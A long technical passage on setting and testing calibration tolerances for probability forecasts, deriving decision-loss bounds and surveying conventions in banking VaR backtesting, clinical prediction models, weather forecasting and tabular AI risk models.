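If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, the threshold τ is 0.10. The staff don't know g, so they monitor whenever the forecast p exceeds τ.

They make the wrong choice only when p and g lie on opposite sides of τ. It then costs more than the right choice by

(C + M)|g − τ|.

Since τ lies between p and g, this is at most (C + M)|g − p|. The avoidable loss, which is the extra cost compared with the best possible use of the same forecasts, therefore averages at most (C + M) × ECE per patient. With costs of 1 and 9, an ECE of 0.02 means an average loss of at most 0.2 cost units per patient. Rossellini and colleagues prove the same result with the costs scaled to add up to 1, which makes the bound equal to the ECE.

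A loss of 0.2 can be as large as the whole benefit of using a model. In the earlier example of complications after an operation, 400 of 1,000 patients had a forecast of 5%, 500 had 20% and 100 had 50%, and all three forecasts were correct. The average loss per patient would be 0.83 if the staff monitored everyone and 1.53 if they monitored no one. Monitoring only the patients above 10% gives a loss of 0.63, so the model reduces the loss by 0.20 per patient compared with monitoring everyone. Suppose another model differs only in giving the first 400 patients a forecast just above 10%. Its ECE is only 0.02 (an error of 5 points for 40% of patients), but the staff would monitor everyone, and the model would not reduce the loss at all.

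A larger ECE can also cost nothing. The earlier regression for pumps gave forecasts of 4.2%, 15.8%, 15.8% and 44.2% for four equally common kinds of pump, whose true failure frequencies were 10%, 10%, 10% and 50%. Every forecast was wrong by 5.8 points. Here is what the error costs an engineer who services the pumps with forecasts above τ:

| Cost of a false alarm and of a miss | τ | Avoidable loss per pump | Upper limit from the ECE |
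|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |

Forecasts fall on the wrong side of the threshold only in the second row. There, the engineer services the two middle kinds of pump because their forecast of 15.8% is above the 12.5% threshold, although their true frequency is below it. In the first row, the true frequency of those pumps equals the threshold, so servicing them costs the same as leaving them alone.

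The ECE gives such a loose limit because it allows for all of the error to be where it does the most damage. A modeller who can limit the largest error, ε, gets a much better one. Forecasts further than ε from τ then always lead to the right action, and a forecast at a distance d from τ costs at most (C + M)(ε − d). If the forecasts are evenly spread around the threshold, adding up these losses gives an average of at most

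(C + M)·s·ε²,

where s is the share of cases with forecasts near τ, per unit of forecast. Suppose a fifth of all patients have forecasts between 8% and 12%. Then s is 0.2/0.04 = 5, and with costs of 1 and 9 and no error above 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.02. The ECE alone would allow ten times as much. Because the error enters as a square, halving it reduces the limit on the loss to a quarter.

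All of this assumes that the threshold reflects the real costs. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) describes what can happen when it doesn't. If a treatment works and costs almost nothing, everyone should have it. If a guideline nevertheless reserves it for patients at high risk, a model that exaggerates every risk will do better than a calibrated one, because more patients get treated. The problem is the guideline's threshold, and a tolerance derived from it would be meaningless.

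### Other decisions and other measures

Many decisions involve more than two actions. Each action has a cost difference, which is its cost if the event happens minus its cost if it doesn't, and D is the gap between the largest and smallest of these differences. The avoidable loss is at most D times the ECE, because replacing the forecast with the true frequency changes the difference in expected cost between any two actions by at most D|g − p|. With two actions, D is C + M. If the engineer can leave a pump alone (cost 9 if it fails, 0 if not), inspect it (3 or 0.5) or replace it (0 or 1), the cost differences are 9, 2.5 and −1, so D is still 10. Inspection is now the cheapest action when the probability of failure is between about 8% and 14%, but the limit on the loss is the same as it was without the option to inspect.

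The ECE of a model with continuous forecasts is hard to estimate, so a limit based on cutoff calibration error is often more useful. Rossellini and colleagues compare the user with someone who follows a monotone rule, which switches between acting and not acting at most once as the forecast rises. They prove that the avoidable loss relative to any such rule is at most twice the cutoff error, again multiplied by C + M. The comparison leaves out rules that few people would want, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

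The factor of two is there for monotone rules that act on low forecasts instead of high ones. If the alternative is to act above some other cutoff t, the two rules differ only on the single interval between τ and t, so the loss is at most (C + M) times the cutoff error.

A small distance from calibration gives no such protection. Rossellini and colleagues show this with an event that happens in 75% of cases, a false alarm that costs 0.75 and a miss that costs 0.25, so that τ is 0.75. The model forecasts slightly above 75% whenever the event won't happen and slightly below 75% whenever it will. Changing all the forecasts to 75% would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is almost zero. But the user acts in exactly the wrong cases. False alarms cost 0.25 × 0.75 per case on average and misses cost 0.75 × 0.25, for a total of 3/8. Someone who knew the pattern could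 avoid this whole loss by doing the opposite. The ECE is almost exactly 3/8 and the cutoff error almost exactly 3/16, so the user's loss is about as large as it can be for those values.

If a model's distance from calibration, δ, is small, adding random noise to its forecasts can make it safer to use. Cases with almost equal forecasts on either side of the threshold then receive nearly the same mixture of new forecasts, so the mistakes are no longer systematic. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that this can reduce the ECE and the avoidable loss to the order of √δ, which is about 0.01 for a distance of 0.0001, leaving out the constant. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no other method of adjusting forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better rate.

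### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the costs of a decision as net benefit. For n patients, it is

TP/n − (τ/(1 − τ)) × FP/n,

where TP is the number of true positives (patients above the threshold who have the event) and FP is the number of false positives. The factor τ/(1 − τ) equals C/M. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, call it an exchange rate, because it puts harms and benefits on the same scale. A doctor with a threshold of 10% considers one true positive worth nine false positives. The average cost per patient is M times the difference between the event rate and the net benefit, so the policy with the lowest cost has the highest net benefit. A loss of 0.2 cost units in the hospital example is a net benefit of 0.022, or the value of 22 true positives per 1,000 patients.

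Researchers compare a model with two default policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of either policy. The proof by Van Calster and colleagues that a moderately calibrated model is never harmful in this sense becomes short in the version by Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. Let q be the share of patients with forecasts of at least τ, and r the frequency of the event among them. The model's net benefit is then

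q(r − τ)/(1 − τ).

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, so the model is better than treating no one exactly when r is above τ. It is better than treating everyone exactly when the event frequency among the untreated patients is below τ. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every group of treated patients with the same forecast has an event frequency equal to that forecast, which is at least τ, so the frequency among all treated patients can't be below τ. By the same argument, the frequency among untreated patients can't be above τ.

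Hoessly points out that the guarantee holds for the population as a whole but can fail in a subgroup. In the hospital example, patients with only high blood pressure had a forecast of 20% but a true frequency of 10%. With a threshold of 15%, the staff would monitor all of these patients, when it would be better to monitor none of them.

Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients in each of many settings and distorted the forecasts in different ways. Every distortion lowered the net benefit. A model could become harmful if it understated risks at a threshold below the event rate or overstated them at a threshold above it. Overconfident models do both. Forecasts that were too close to the event rate lost some value but never became harmful.

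They found the same pattern in a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes of men treated for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue. The model was developed on data from 150 Norwegian patients and had a calibration slope of 0.53 when tested on 315 patients in Indiana. It did worse than one of the default policies at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it was no longer harmful.

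### Kerr's objection

Beating both default policies is a low standard, because a model that does so may still be miscalibrated enough that recalibration would improve it substantially. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from earlier work by Kathleen Kerr, one of its authors, and describes such miscalibration as harmful too.

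Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, discuss a model that doubles every risk, used with a treatment threshold of 6%. Patients with forecasts between 6% and 12% get the treatment although their true risks are between 3% and 6%, so on average it does them more harm than good. Here are invented numbers for such a model:

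| Patients | Forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 1% |
| 300 | 8% | 4% |
| 200 | 40% | 20% |

The model's net benefit is equivalent to 23.4 true positives per 1,000 patients. Treating no one gives 0 and treating everyone gives −3.2, so the model beats both and passes the test. If the forecasts were halved, the middle group would not be treated and the net benefit would rise by more than a quarter, to 29.8.

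Something similar may be true of an American calculator for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Guidelines recommended statins for people with a risk above 7.5%, which implies that the benefit of treating someone who would have had an event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. Mishra and colleagues checked the calculator on 538 Black men, whose average forecast was 12.5% although only 7.1% had an event. They report net benefit as a share of the highest possible value, which would require treating exactly the right people. The calculator's net benefit was 0.175, better than either default policy, and the best possible recalibration would have raised it to an estimated 0.362. These estimates are very uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the calculator's net benefit runs from −0.08 to 0.43.

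Kerr's objection is a good reason to base a tolerance on the avoidable loss, which compares the model with a recalibrated version of itself. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if the event becomes more common as the forecast rises, a model has the highest net benefit that recalibration can give it if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. Errors elsewhere affect that decision only if they move a forecast across the threshold.

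### Rare events

A forecast of 0.1% for an event with a true frequency of 1% is too low by a factor of ten, yet the absolute error is only 0.009, which would be within most tolerances meant for common events. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 199 for a miss, the threshold for acting is 0.5%. The forecast is below that threshold, so the user doesn't act and loses 1.99 per case on average, compared with 0.99 if they had acted.

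Since (C + M)/C is 1/τ, the avoidable loss, measured in false alarms, is at most ECE/τ. The tolerance can therefore be set as a fraction of the threshold. An ECE of at most τ/5 keeps the loss to at most 0.2 false alarms per case. That limit is 0.02 for a threshold of 10% and 0.001 for a threshold of 0.5%. Even this limit may be too loose for a rare event. If the event happens in 0.1% of cases, a user with a 0.5% threshold who never acts loses only 0.199 false alarms per case, so the accepted loss should be far smaller than that.

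Another option is to limit the ratio of the true frequency to the forecast, for example to between 0.8 and 1.25. This is easier to explain, but checking it takes a lot of data. If the event frequency is 0.1%, you need 100,000 cases to get 100 events on average.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts large coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers oversampled the rare cases to fit the model, and before recalibration the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.054, so the forecasts were about 18 times too high on average. The calibration slope was 0.94, close to the ideal of 1. Adjusting the intercept brought the ratio to 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 2.00. A tolerance of 25% in either direction would be reasonable for this model, but the confidence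 interval is too wide to show that the model meets it.

### Unequal harms

The threshold τ already reflects that missing an invasive tumour is usually much worse than operating on a benign one. If τ is 0.10, failing to operate when the true frequency is 0.11 adds as much expected harm as operating when it is 0.09. Setting a stricter tolerance for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high, for the same reason, would therefore count the harm of a missed tumour twice.

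Large errors are a partial exception. With losses of 1 and 9, a forecast that is too high can add at most 1 to the loss per case, while one that is too low can add up to 9. The average loss includes this difference, but a hospital may still want to rule out the worst cases separately.

A one-sided tolerance makes sense when the costs leave something out, or when someone refuses to trade one harm against another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. Its net benefit appeared higher than that of both default policies. But nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge, and doctors who trusted the classification might have given up on some of them too early. The paper therefore advises against using the threshold to limit treatment. A hospital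 could decide that forecasts of death must never be more than two percentage points too high, but accept larger errors in the other direction. Calibration data cannot settle this choice of values, and whoever makes it should give the reason.

### Many users

A weather service doesn't know its users' thresholds. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines *calibration decision loss* as the largest avoidable loss that any user could suffer, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) report that this loss lies between the square of the ECE and the ECE itself, up to constant factors. With an ECE of 0.02, some possible user loses at least about 0.0004, and no user loses much more than 0.02 to 0.04.

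If a model's forecasts are continuous, no finite sample is enough to estimate this worst case, for the same reason that the ECE can't be estimated. Gopalan and colleagues show that estimating it becomes possible if the alternatives are limited to monotone rules, or to rules that switch between acting and not acting only a few times. Requiring the alternatives to change smoothly with the forecast is not enough.

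A forecaster who knows roughly what range the thresholds lie in needs to check the limit on the loss only at thresholds in that range. For statins, Mishra and colleagues give 5% to 10% as the range of risks that may affect treatment. If a false alarm does the same harm to all users, the lowest threshold requires the smallest ECE, because the limit is ECE/τ.

Users with different thresholds may also see different kinds of cases. Kerr and colleagues constructed a population with two subgroups, one using a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. At 40%, a model's net benefit was 0.196 in the whole population but 0.143 in the subgroup that used that threshold. At 60%, it was 0.134 in the whole population but 0.191 in the other subgroup. A tolerance for several groups of users should therefore apply to each group separately.

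*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that even perfectly calibrated forecasts aren't equally useful to everyone. The hospital model's forecasts are 5%, 20% and 50%, so it is no use to someone who monitors patients above a threshold of 3%, because they would monitor every patient anyway.

### Forecasts as information

Some people want a forecast without having a decision to make, or before they know what the decision is. For example, a patient may want to know their chance of surviving five years. In these cases there is no decision threshold to derive a tolerance from, so someone has to judge how large an error would be misleading.

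Average error is a poor basis for setting a tolerance when forecasts are given to individual patients. If 5% of patients get forecasts that are 40 points too low and the rest get correct ones, the ECE is only 0.02. A limit on the largest error, or on the error that 90% of patients stay below, protects individual patients better. For low probabilities, the limit should also be on relative error, because being told 1% instead of 4% may matter more to a patient than being told 51% instead of 54%.

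No tolerance, however tight, turns a moderately calibrated forecast into a patient's own risk, since different kinds of patient can still share a forecast.

### Writing down a tolerance

The following steps use the hospital's costs and a model that gives a fifth of patients a forecast between 8% and 12%. For simplicity, we assume this model would also save 0.20 per patient if perfectly calibrated.

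1. Name the action and the people who take it, and put the costs of a false alarm and a miss in the same units. Here they are 1 and 9, so τ is 0.10. If people disagree about the costs, record the range of thresholds.
2. Estimate how much the forecasts would save over the better default policy if they were perfectly calibrated, and decide how much of this saving you can afford to lose. A tenth of 0.20 is 0.02 per patient.
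3. Divide the accepted loss by C + M to get a tolerance for the ECE, or for the cutoff error if the only alternatives are to act above a different cutoff. Here it is 0.002, which is too strict to check with most validation samples.
4. If so, limit the largest error near the threshold instead. The formula for evenly spread forecasts gives √(0.02/(10 × 5)), or two percentage points.
5. For a rare event, write the tolerance as a fraction of the threshold or as a ratio.
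6. Decide whether the limit is the same in both directions and which groups must meet it separately, and give the reasons.
7. Record all of this before looking at any outcomes in the validation sample.

The hospital's tolerance might then read: "For extra monitoring at a threshold of 10%, forecasts between 5% and 20% may differ from the true frequency by at most two percentage points. For forecasts below 5%, the true frequency must be under 10%, and for forecasts above 20%, it must be over 10%. These limits apply separately to patients with and without diabetes."

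## Tolerances that practitioners use

Few fields derive their tolerances from costs in this way. The most explicit tolerance in wide use comes from banking, where the number of days on which a bank's trading losses exceed the level it forecast helps determine how much capital it must hold.

### Banking

A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is a forecast of how large a trading loss could be. If the 99% VaR for tomorrow is 10 million euros, the bank should have a 1% chance of losing more than that. Supervisors compare these forecasts with actual results, which they call backtesting. They call a day with a loss larger than the VaR an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 99% VaR model has an average of 2.5 exceptions a year.

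The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a traffic-light rule in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now called amber), and ten or more in the red zone.

If the days are independent, a correct model stays in the green zone with probability

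Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.892,

where k runs from 0 to 4 and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. It therefore leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives the result for a model with twice the permitted exception rate, which stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. These results match the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which also imply the rest of this table:

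| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If losses are normally distributed, a VaR that is 12% too small produces exceptions on 2% of days, and one that is 19% too small produces them on 3%. A model that understates risk by 12% therefore often falls in the green zone.

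The boundaries come from sampling variation. The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the first count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer (the exact figure is 95.88%). Because five itself is in the yellow zone, the false alarm rate is 10.8%, not the 5% that the definition might suggest. Starting the zone at six would cut false alarms to 4.1%, but a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions would then stay in the green zone 61.6% of the time. The Basel Committee chose three zones because it concluded that no single cutoff keeps both kinds of mistake rare.

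More data would make it easier to tell a correct model from a faulty one. With 1,000 days, the same definition would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions. A correct model would then leave the green zone about 8% of the time, and a model with twice the permitted exception rate would stay in it only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the bank's portfolio and the markets may change completely.

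False alarms also accumulate over time, and a correct model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten separate years. In 1996 the Basel Committee wrote that it had no interest in punishing banks for bad luck, but a bank in the yellow zone should still expect to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound.

The size of the penalty has a different basis from the boundaries. The Committee wanted the extra capital to bring a model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99th percentile is 13% further out than the 98th. The same calculation for the other counts gives increases very close to those in the current rule, which multiplies a bank's risk measure by 1.50 in the green zone and by more in the others:

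| Exceptions | Increase implied by a normal distribution | Current multiplier | Increase over 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 18% | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 22% | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 26% | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 29% | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 2.00 | 33% |

In 1996 the multiplier rose from 3 to 4, rather than from 1.5 to 2 as it does now, so the proportional penalties have hardly changed. The Committee also cites fat tails (the tendency of markets to produce extreme losses more often than a normal distribution would) as a reason for its choice of increments, but the increments include no visible allowance for them. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, five exceptions would call for an increase of 25%.

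#### What the rule requires today

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the zones and applies them to the whole trading book. The bank compares each day's 99% VaR with its actual profit or loss, and with the profit or loss it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. It counts exceptions separately for each comparison and uses the larger count. A day with missing data counts as an exception. In the amber zone the supervisor imposes the higher multiplier, and in the red zone it raises the multiplier automatically or may forbid the bank to use the model.

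Taking the larger of two counts makes the rule stricter than its probability table implies. If each kind of loss exceeds the VaR on exactly 1% of days, the chance of leaving the green zone is 10.8% when the exceptions always coincide and 20.4% when they are independent. For most banks, the chance is presumably somewhere in between.

Each trading desk faces a separate and much looser test. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the Committee's probabilities, a desk with a true exception rate of 5% at the 99% level, five times the intended 1%, still stays within the 12-exception limit 51.8% of the time. A second test compares the profits and losses from the desk's risk model with those from the bank's full valuation, which may catch some faults that the exception count misses.

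Under the rules the BIS publishes, banks now calculate the capital requirement from expected shortfall at the 97.5% level instead of from VaR. Expected shortfall at this level is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For a normal distribution, it is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). With fat tails the two can differ, and counting exceptions doesn't measure how large the worst losses are.

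The rule also counts four exceptions in one week the same as four spread over the year, although the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. *Panel Discussion*, a commentary on the original framework, points out that the framework treats a year as 250 independent experiments. When exceptions cluster, the yearly count varies more than the binomial formula implies, so a model with the right average rate will reach the red zone more often than the calculated 1 year in 4,000. The Basel Committee accepted in 1996 that a sudden change in the markets could give an accurate model ten exceptions, but said that supervisors should allow for this only in extraordinary circumstances.

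### Medicine

Medical researchers have no equivalent of the Basel rule, but some papers state limits for the calibration slope, usually a symmetric range around 1. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, call a model good if its slope is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its C-statistic is at least 0.7. They chose these numbers to illustrate a method for estimating how likely a model is to perform well in a new population. They acknowledge that the definition of a good model is debatable and recommend that researchers set their criteria beforehand in a published protocol.

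A model's chance of being judged good can depend heavily on the range allowed for its calibration slope. Snell and colleagues tested a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, on 10,002 patients from 12 studies. When they required a C-statistic of only 0.65 and re-estimated the model's intercept for each population, the model had a 43% chance of meeting their criteria in a new population. Widening the range for the slope to 0.8–1.2 raised the chance to 73%.

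Suppose a forecast of 50% is correct and the calibration curve is straight on the log-odds scale. Among cases with a forecast of 90%, the event then happens 88% of the time if the slope is 0.9, 85% if it is 0.8, and 82% if it is 0.7. Whether a difference of two or eight points matters depends on the decision, which the range of slopes does not take into account.

The meaning of a slope also depends on how it is calculated. *Changing performance of surgical risk scores*, a study of patients with infected heart valves, calls calibration acceptable if the slope is between 0.7 and 1.3 and the intercept is between −0.1 and 0.1. These values describe a straight line through the observed death rates plotted against the forecasts, not a regression on the log-odds, so an intercept of 0.1 means ten percentage points. A score with a slope of 1.3 and an intercept of 0.1 would pass, although 16.5% of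 patients with a forecast of 5% would die. On the log-odds scale, an intercept of 0.1 with a slope of 1 would mean that only 5.5% of those patients die.

The same ambiguity affects a model in *Prediction of Long-Term Physical, Mental, and Cognitive Problems Following Critical Illness*. The researchers decided it needed no recalibration because the slope was 0.92 and the intercept 0.11. A forecast of 50% corresponds to a frequency of about 53% if the intercept is on the log-odds scale, and 57% if it is on the probability scale. The calibration graph also combined the 864 patients from the external validation with the internal validation data, so the graph probably makes the model look better than it would on new patients alone.

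#### Observed-to-expected ratios

Researchers tend to describe observed-to-expected ratios in words instead of testing them against a limit. *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer*, a systematic review, uses the inverse ratio, expected to observed. It describes a model with a ratio of 1.04 as well calibrated, one with 0.94 as slightly underpredicting, and one with 1.20 as tending to overpredict. In another group of patients, the first model had a ratio of 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.22. That interval includes both 1, which is perfect agreement, and 1.20, the ratio the review describes as tending to overpredict.

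*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.29, so the model almost certainly underestimates the risk. The ratio would still fall within a limit of 25% in either direction, so such a limit allows considerable underestimation even when a missed cancer is the main concern.

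An average ratio close to 1 can also hide large errors in individual hospitals. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models on 46,914 patients in 18 countries. One model had a pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.96, which would pass almost any limit. But the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.21 to 4.28, so the model might predict nearly five times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and fewer than a quarter as many in another. Across the eight models, pooled ratios ranged from 0.18 to 2.59 and calibration slopes from 0.22 to 1.22. De Jong and colleagues concluded that even the two most promising models needed recalibration before routine use.

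#### How many models would pass

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) uses strict limits that were registered before a large simulation in which every patient's true risk was known. A model is called weakly calibrated if its average forecast is within 0.01 of the true average risk, its slope is between 0.9 and 1.1, and its intercept is within 0.1 of zero on the log-odds scale. The first limit allows an observed-to-expected ratio from about 0.91 to 1.11 when the event happens in 10% of patients, but only 0.97 to 1.03 when it happens in 30%. For an event rate of 3%, Ebrahim tightened the limit to 0.003, which again allows 0.91 to 1.11.

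Many good models would fail. With 3,000 patients in the fitting sample and an event rate of 10%, a penalized form of logistic regression passed in about 75% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, no method passed in more than half of the samples. Ebrahim compared the forecasts with the true risks, so noisy validation did not cause these failures. They also occurred when the regression had exactly the right form.

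These limits also conflict with the usual way of choosing a sample size, which aims for an average calibration slope of 0.9, the lower edge of the range from 0.9 to 1.1. That target requires between 323 and 1,845 patients in Ebrahim's main scenarios, but if the median slope is also 0.9, half of the models built this way fall below the range. Pavlou and colleagues used a wider range, 0.85 to 1.15, and found that a model with 20 predictors had about an 80% chance of falling inside it. They describe the choice of target as subjective.

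#### Guidance without a cut-off

The main guidance for medical researchers gives ideal values for calibration measures but no limits on how far a model may depart from them. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend reporting the slope, the intercept and the observed-to-expected ratio with confidence intervals, along with a smoothed calibration curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in the table *Summary points on calibration*, recommend considering an update when a model is poorly calibrated, but don't define poor calibration by a number.

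An example from Riley and colleagues shows why a universal cut-off would be hard to defend. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, which would pass a limit on that ratio, but its slope was 0.72, which would fail most limits on slope. The largest errors were at forecasts above 30%, where the true risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower. A doctor would probably treat those patients as high-risk anyway. Between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change, the forecasts were accurate. The model could therefore be acceptable under a tolerance that took the decision into account, but not under one that required a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

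### Weather

Weather services check forecasts continually, and they generally compare a new forecasting system with the one it would replace instead of setting a fixed limit on calibration error. They can use consistency bars, which Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed in 2007, to judge whether chance could explain the departures from the diagonal in a reliability diagram. The analyst assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, simulates outcomes from them many times, and draws a bar for each bin showing where most of the simulated frequencies fall. The consistency band for solar-flare forecasts described earlier applies the same idea to a whole curve.

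For the forecaster in the rain table, the bars that cover at least 90% of simulated outcomes are:

| Forecast of rain | Days | Consistency bar | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 6% to 14% | 8% |
| 70% | 40 | 58% to 83% | 75% |
| 90% | 15 | 73% to 100% | 93% |

All three observed frequencies lie inside their bars, as they should. But the last bar is too long to reliably detect a bad forecaster. If the true chance of rain on days with a 90% forecast were only 75%, the observed frequency would still fall inside the bar 69% of the time. The bars are too short when neighbouring days have similar weather, because 40 such days contain less information than 40 independent ones.

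Some reliability diagrams also include a "no-skill" line, halfway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate. A forecast p has a smaller expected squared error than the base rate c when the true frequency is closer to p than to c. With a base rate of 32%, a forecast of 90% has the smaller expected error if it rains more than 61% of the time when that forecast is given. This tests whether the forecast is better than no forecast, so it tolerates large calibration errors, as does comparing net benefit with that of the default policies. For seasonal forecasts, Antje Weisheimer and Tim Palmer proposed a five-step scale in 2014 based on the slope of a line through the reliability diagram.

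Many weather forecasts come from an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters check an ensemble's calibration with a rank histogram, which works like a PIT histogram. For example, they rank each observed temperature among the temperatures in the ensemble. If an ensemble of 50 simulations is calibrated, each of the 51 possible ranks is equally likely. Over a year of daily forecasts, each rank should occur about seven times, but counts between 2 and 12 are unremarkable.

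The two end ranks together are more informative. The observation should fall outside the ensemble on about 14 days a year. If it falls outside on 40 days, the ensemble is almost certainly too narrow or biased. Forecasters usually judge the overall shape this way.

### Forecasting tournaments and AI systems

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Organizers usually rank the forecasters by the Brier score or the logarithmic score, both of which reward a high probability on what happened. Neither score isolates calibration, which appears separately as a plot or a binned ECE. There is no generally agreed threshold for good enough calibration.

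A pass mark would be difficult to set because most participants answer too few questions. With 100 forecasts and ten bins, chance alone adds about 0.10 to the ECE (see the earlier table of binned ECEs), so a limit of 0.05 would fail nearly all perfectly calibrated forecasters. Questions about the same election or war also tend to have correlated outcomes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

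Some AI systems forecast from tables of data instead. Ebrahim applied the strict limits described above to three tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on a very large number of simulated tables. The user supplies a table of past patients and the network returns a risk for each new one, without any further fitting. These are the shares of simulated samples in which each method was weakly calibrated, with 3,000 past patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%:

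| Method | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 63% to 83% |
| TabICLv2 | 8% to 39% |

Each share for the AI models comes from 150 to 200 samples, so its standard error is at most about four percentage points. The gap between TabICLv2 and the others is much larger than that.

Much of the gap seems to arise because TabICLv2 divides its log-odds by 0.9 before issuing a forecast, which turns 90% into 92%. When Ebrahim removed this step at an event rate of 10%, the share of samples that passed rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. Such a small change can decide whether most samples pass because dividing by 0.9 puts the slope at the edge of the permitted range. The pass rate alone makes TabICLv2 look much worse than the size of its errors suggests.

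With only 200 past patients, the AI models had an advantage. At an event rate of 10%, the median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75 for the penalized regression and between 0.83 and 0.85 for TabICLv2, so both were overconfident, the regression more so. Ebrahim warns that TabICLv2's documentation requires at least 300 rows. Ebrahim chose the limits used in this experiment, and AI developers have not adopted them as a standard.

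### Where the numbers come from

These conventions differ in whether the number comes from the consequences of an error, from sampling variation or from habit.

| Convention | Basis | Example of an error that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basel zones | Sampling variation | Twice the permitted exception rate |
| Basel multipliers | Consequences, since they aim to restore 99% coverage | Understated risk in any model that stays in the green zone |
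| Slope from 0.9 to 1.1 | Habit | A forecast of 90% when the true frequency is 88% |
| Straight-line slope from 0.7 to 1.3, intercept within 0.1 | Habit | A forecast of 5% when the true frequency is 16.5% |
| Consistency bars | Sampling variation | A forecast of 90% on 15 days when the true frequency is 75% |
| No-skill line | Consequences, measured by squared error | A forecast of 90% when the true frequency is 62% and the base rate 32% |

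A limit based on sampling variation changes with the amount of data. With 15 days, most forecasters whose 90% forecasts are 15 points too high fall within a consistency bar. With 10,000 independent days at a forecast of 70%, the bar extends only about 0.75 points on either side, so a forecaster who is wrong by 1.5 points would usually fall outside it, even if the error would change nobody's decision. The Basel boundaries avoid part of this problem because the sample is always 250 days, but the length of a year is unrelated to how much understated risk a bank can survive.

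Conventional limits stay the same as the sample grows and make studies easier to compare. But a researcher who adopts the range from 0.9 to 1.1 still has to check how much miscalibration it allows near the threshold where people act.

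## Testing whether a forecast is within the tolerance

An analyst can check whether a model meets a tolerance only on a validation sample, where chance can hide or exaggerate the model's errors. The usual tool is a significance test, in which the analyst keeps a null hypothesis unless the data clearly contradict it. In most calibration tests, the null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the model were perfectly calibrated, and fails the model if the p-value is below 5%. This procedure tends to pass bad models when the sample is small and to fail good ones when it is large.

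### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

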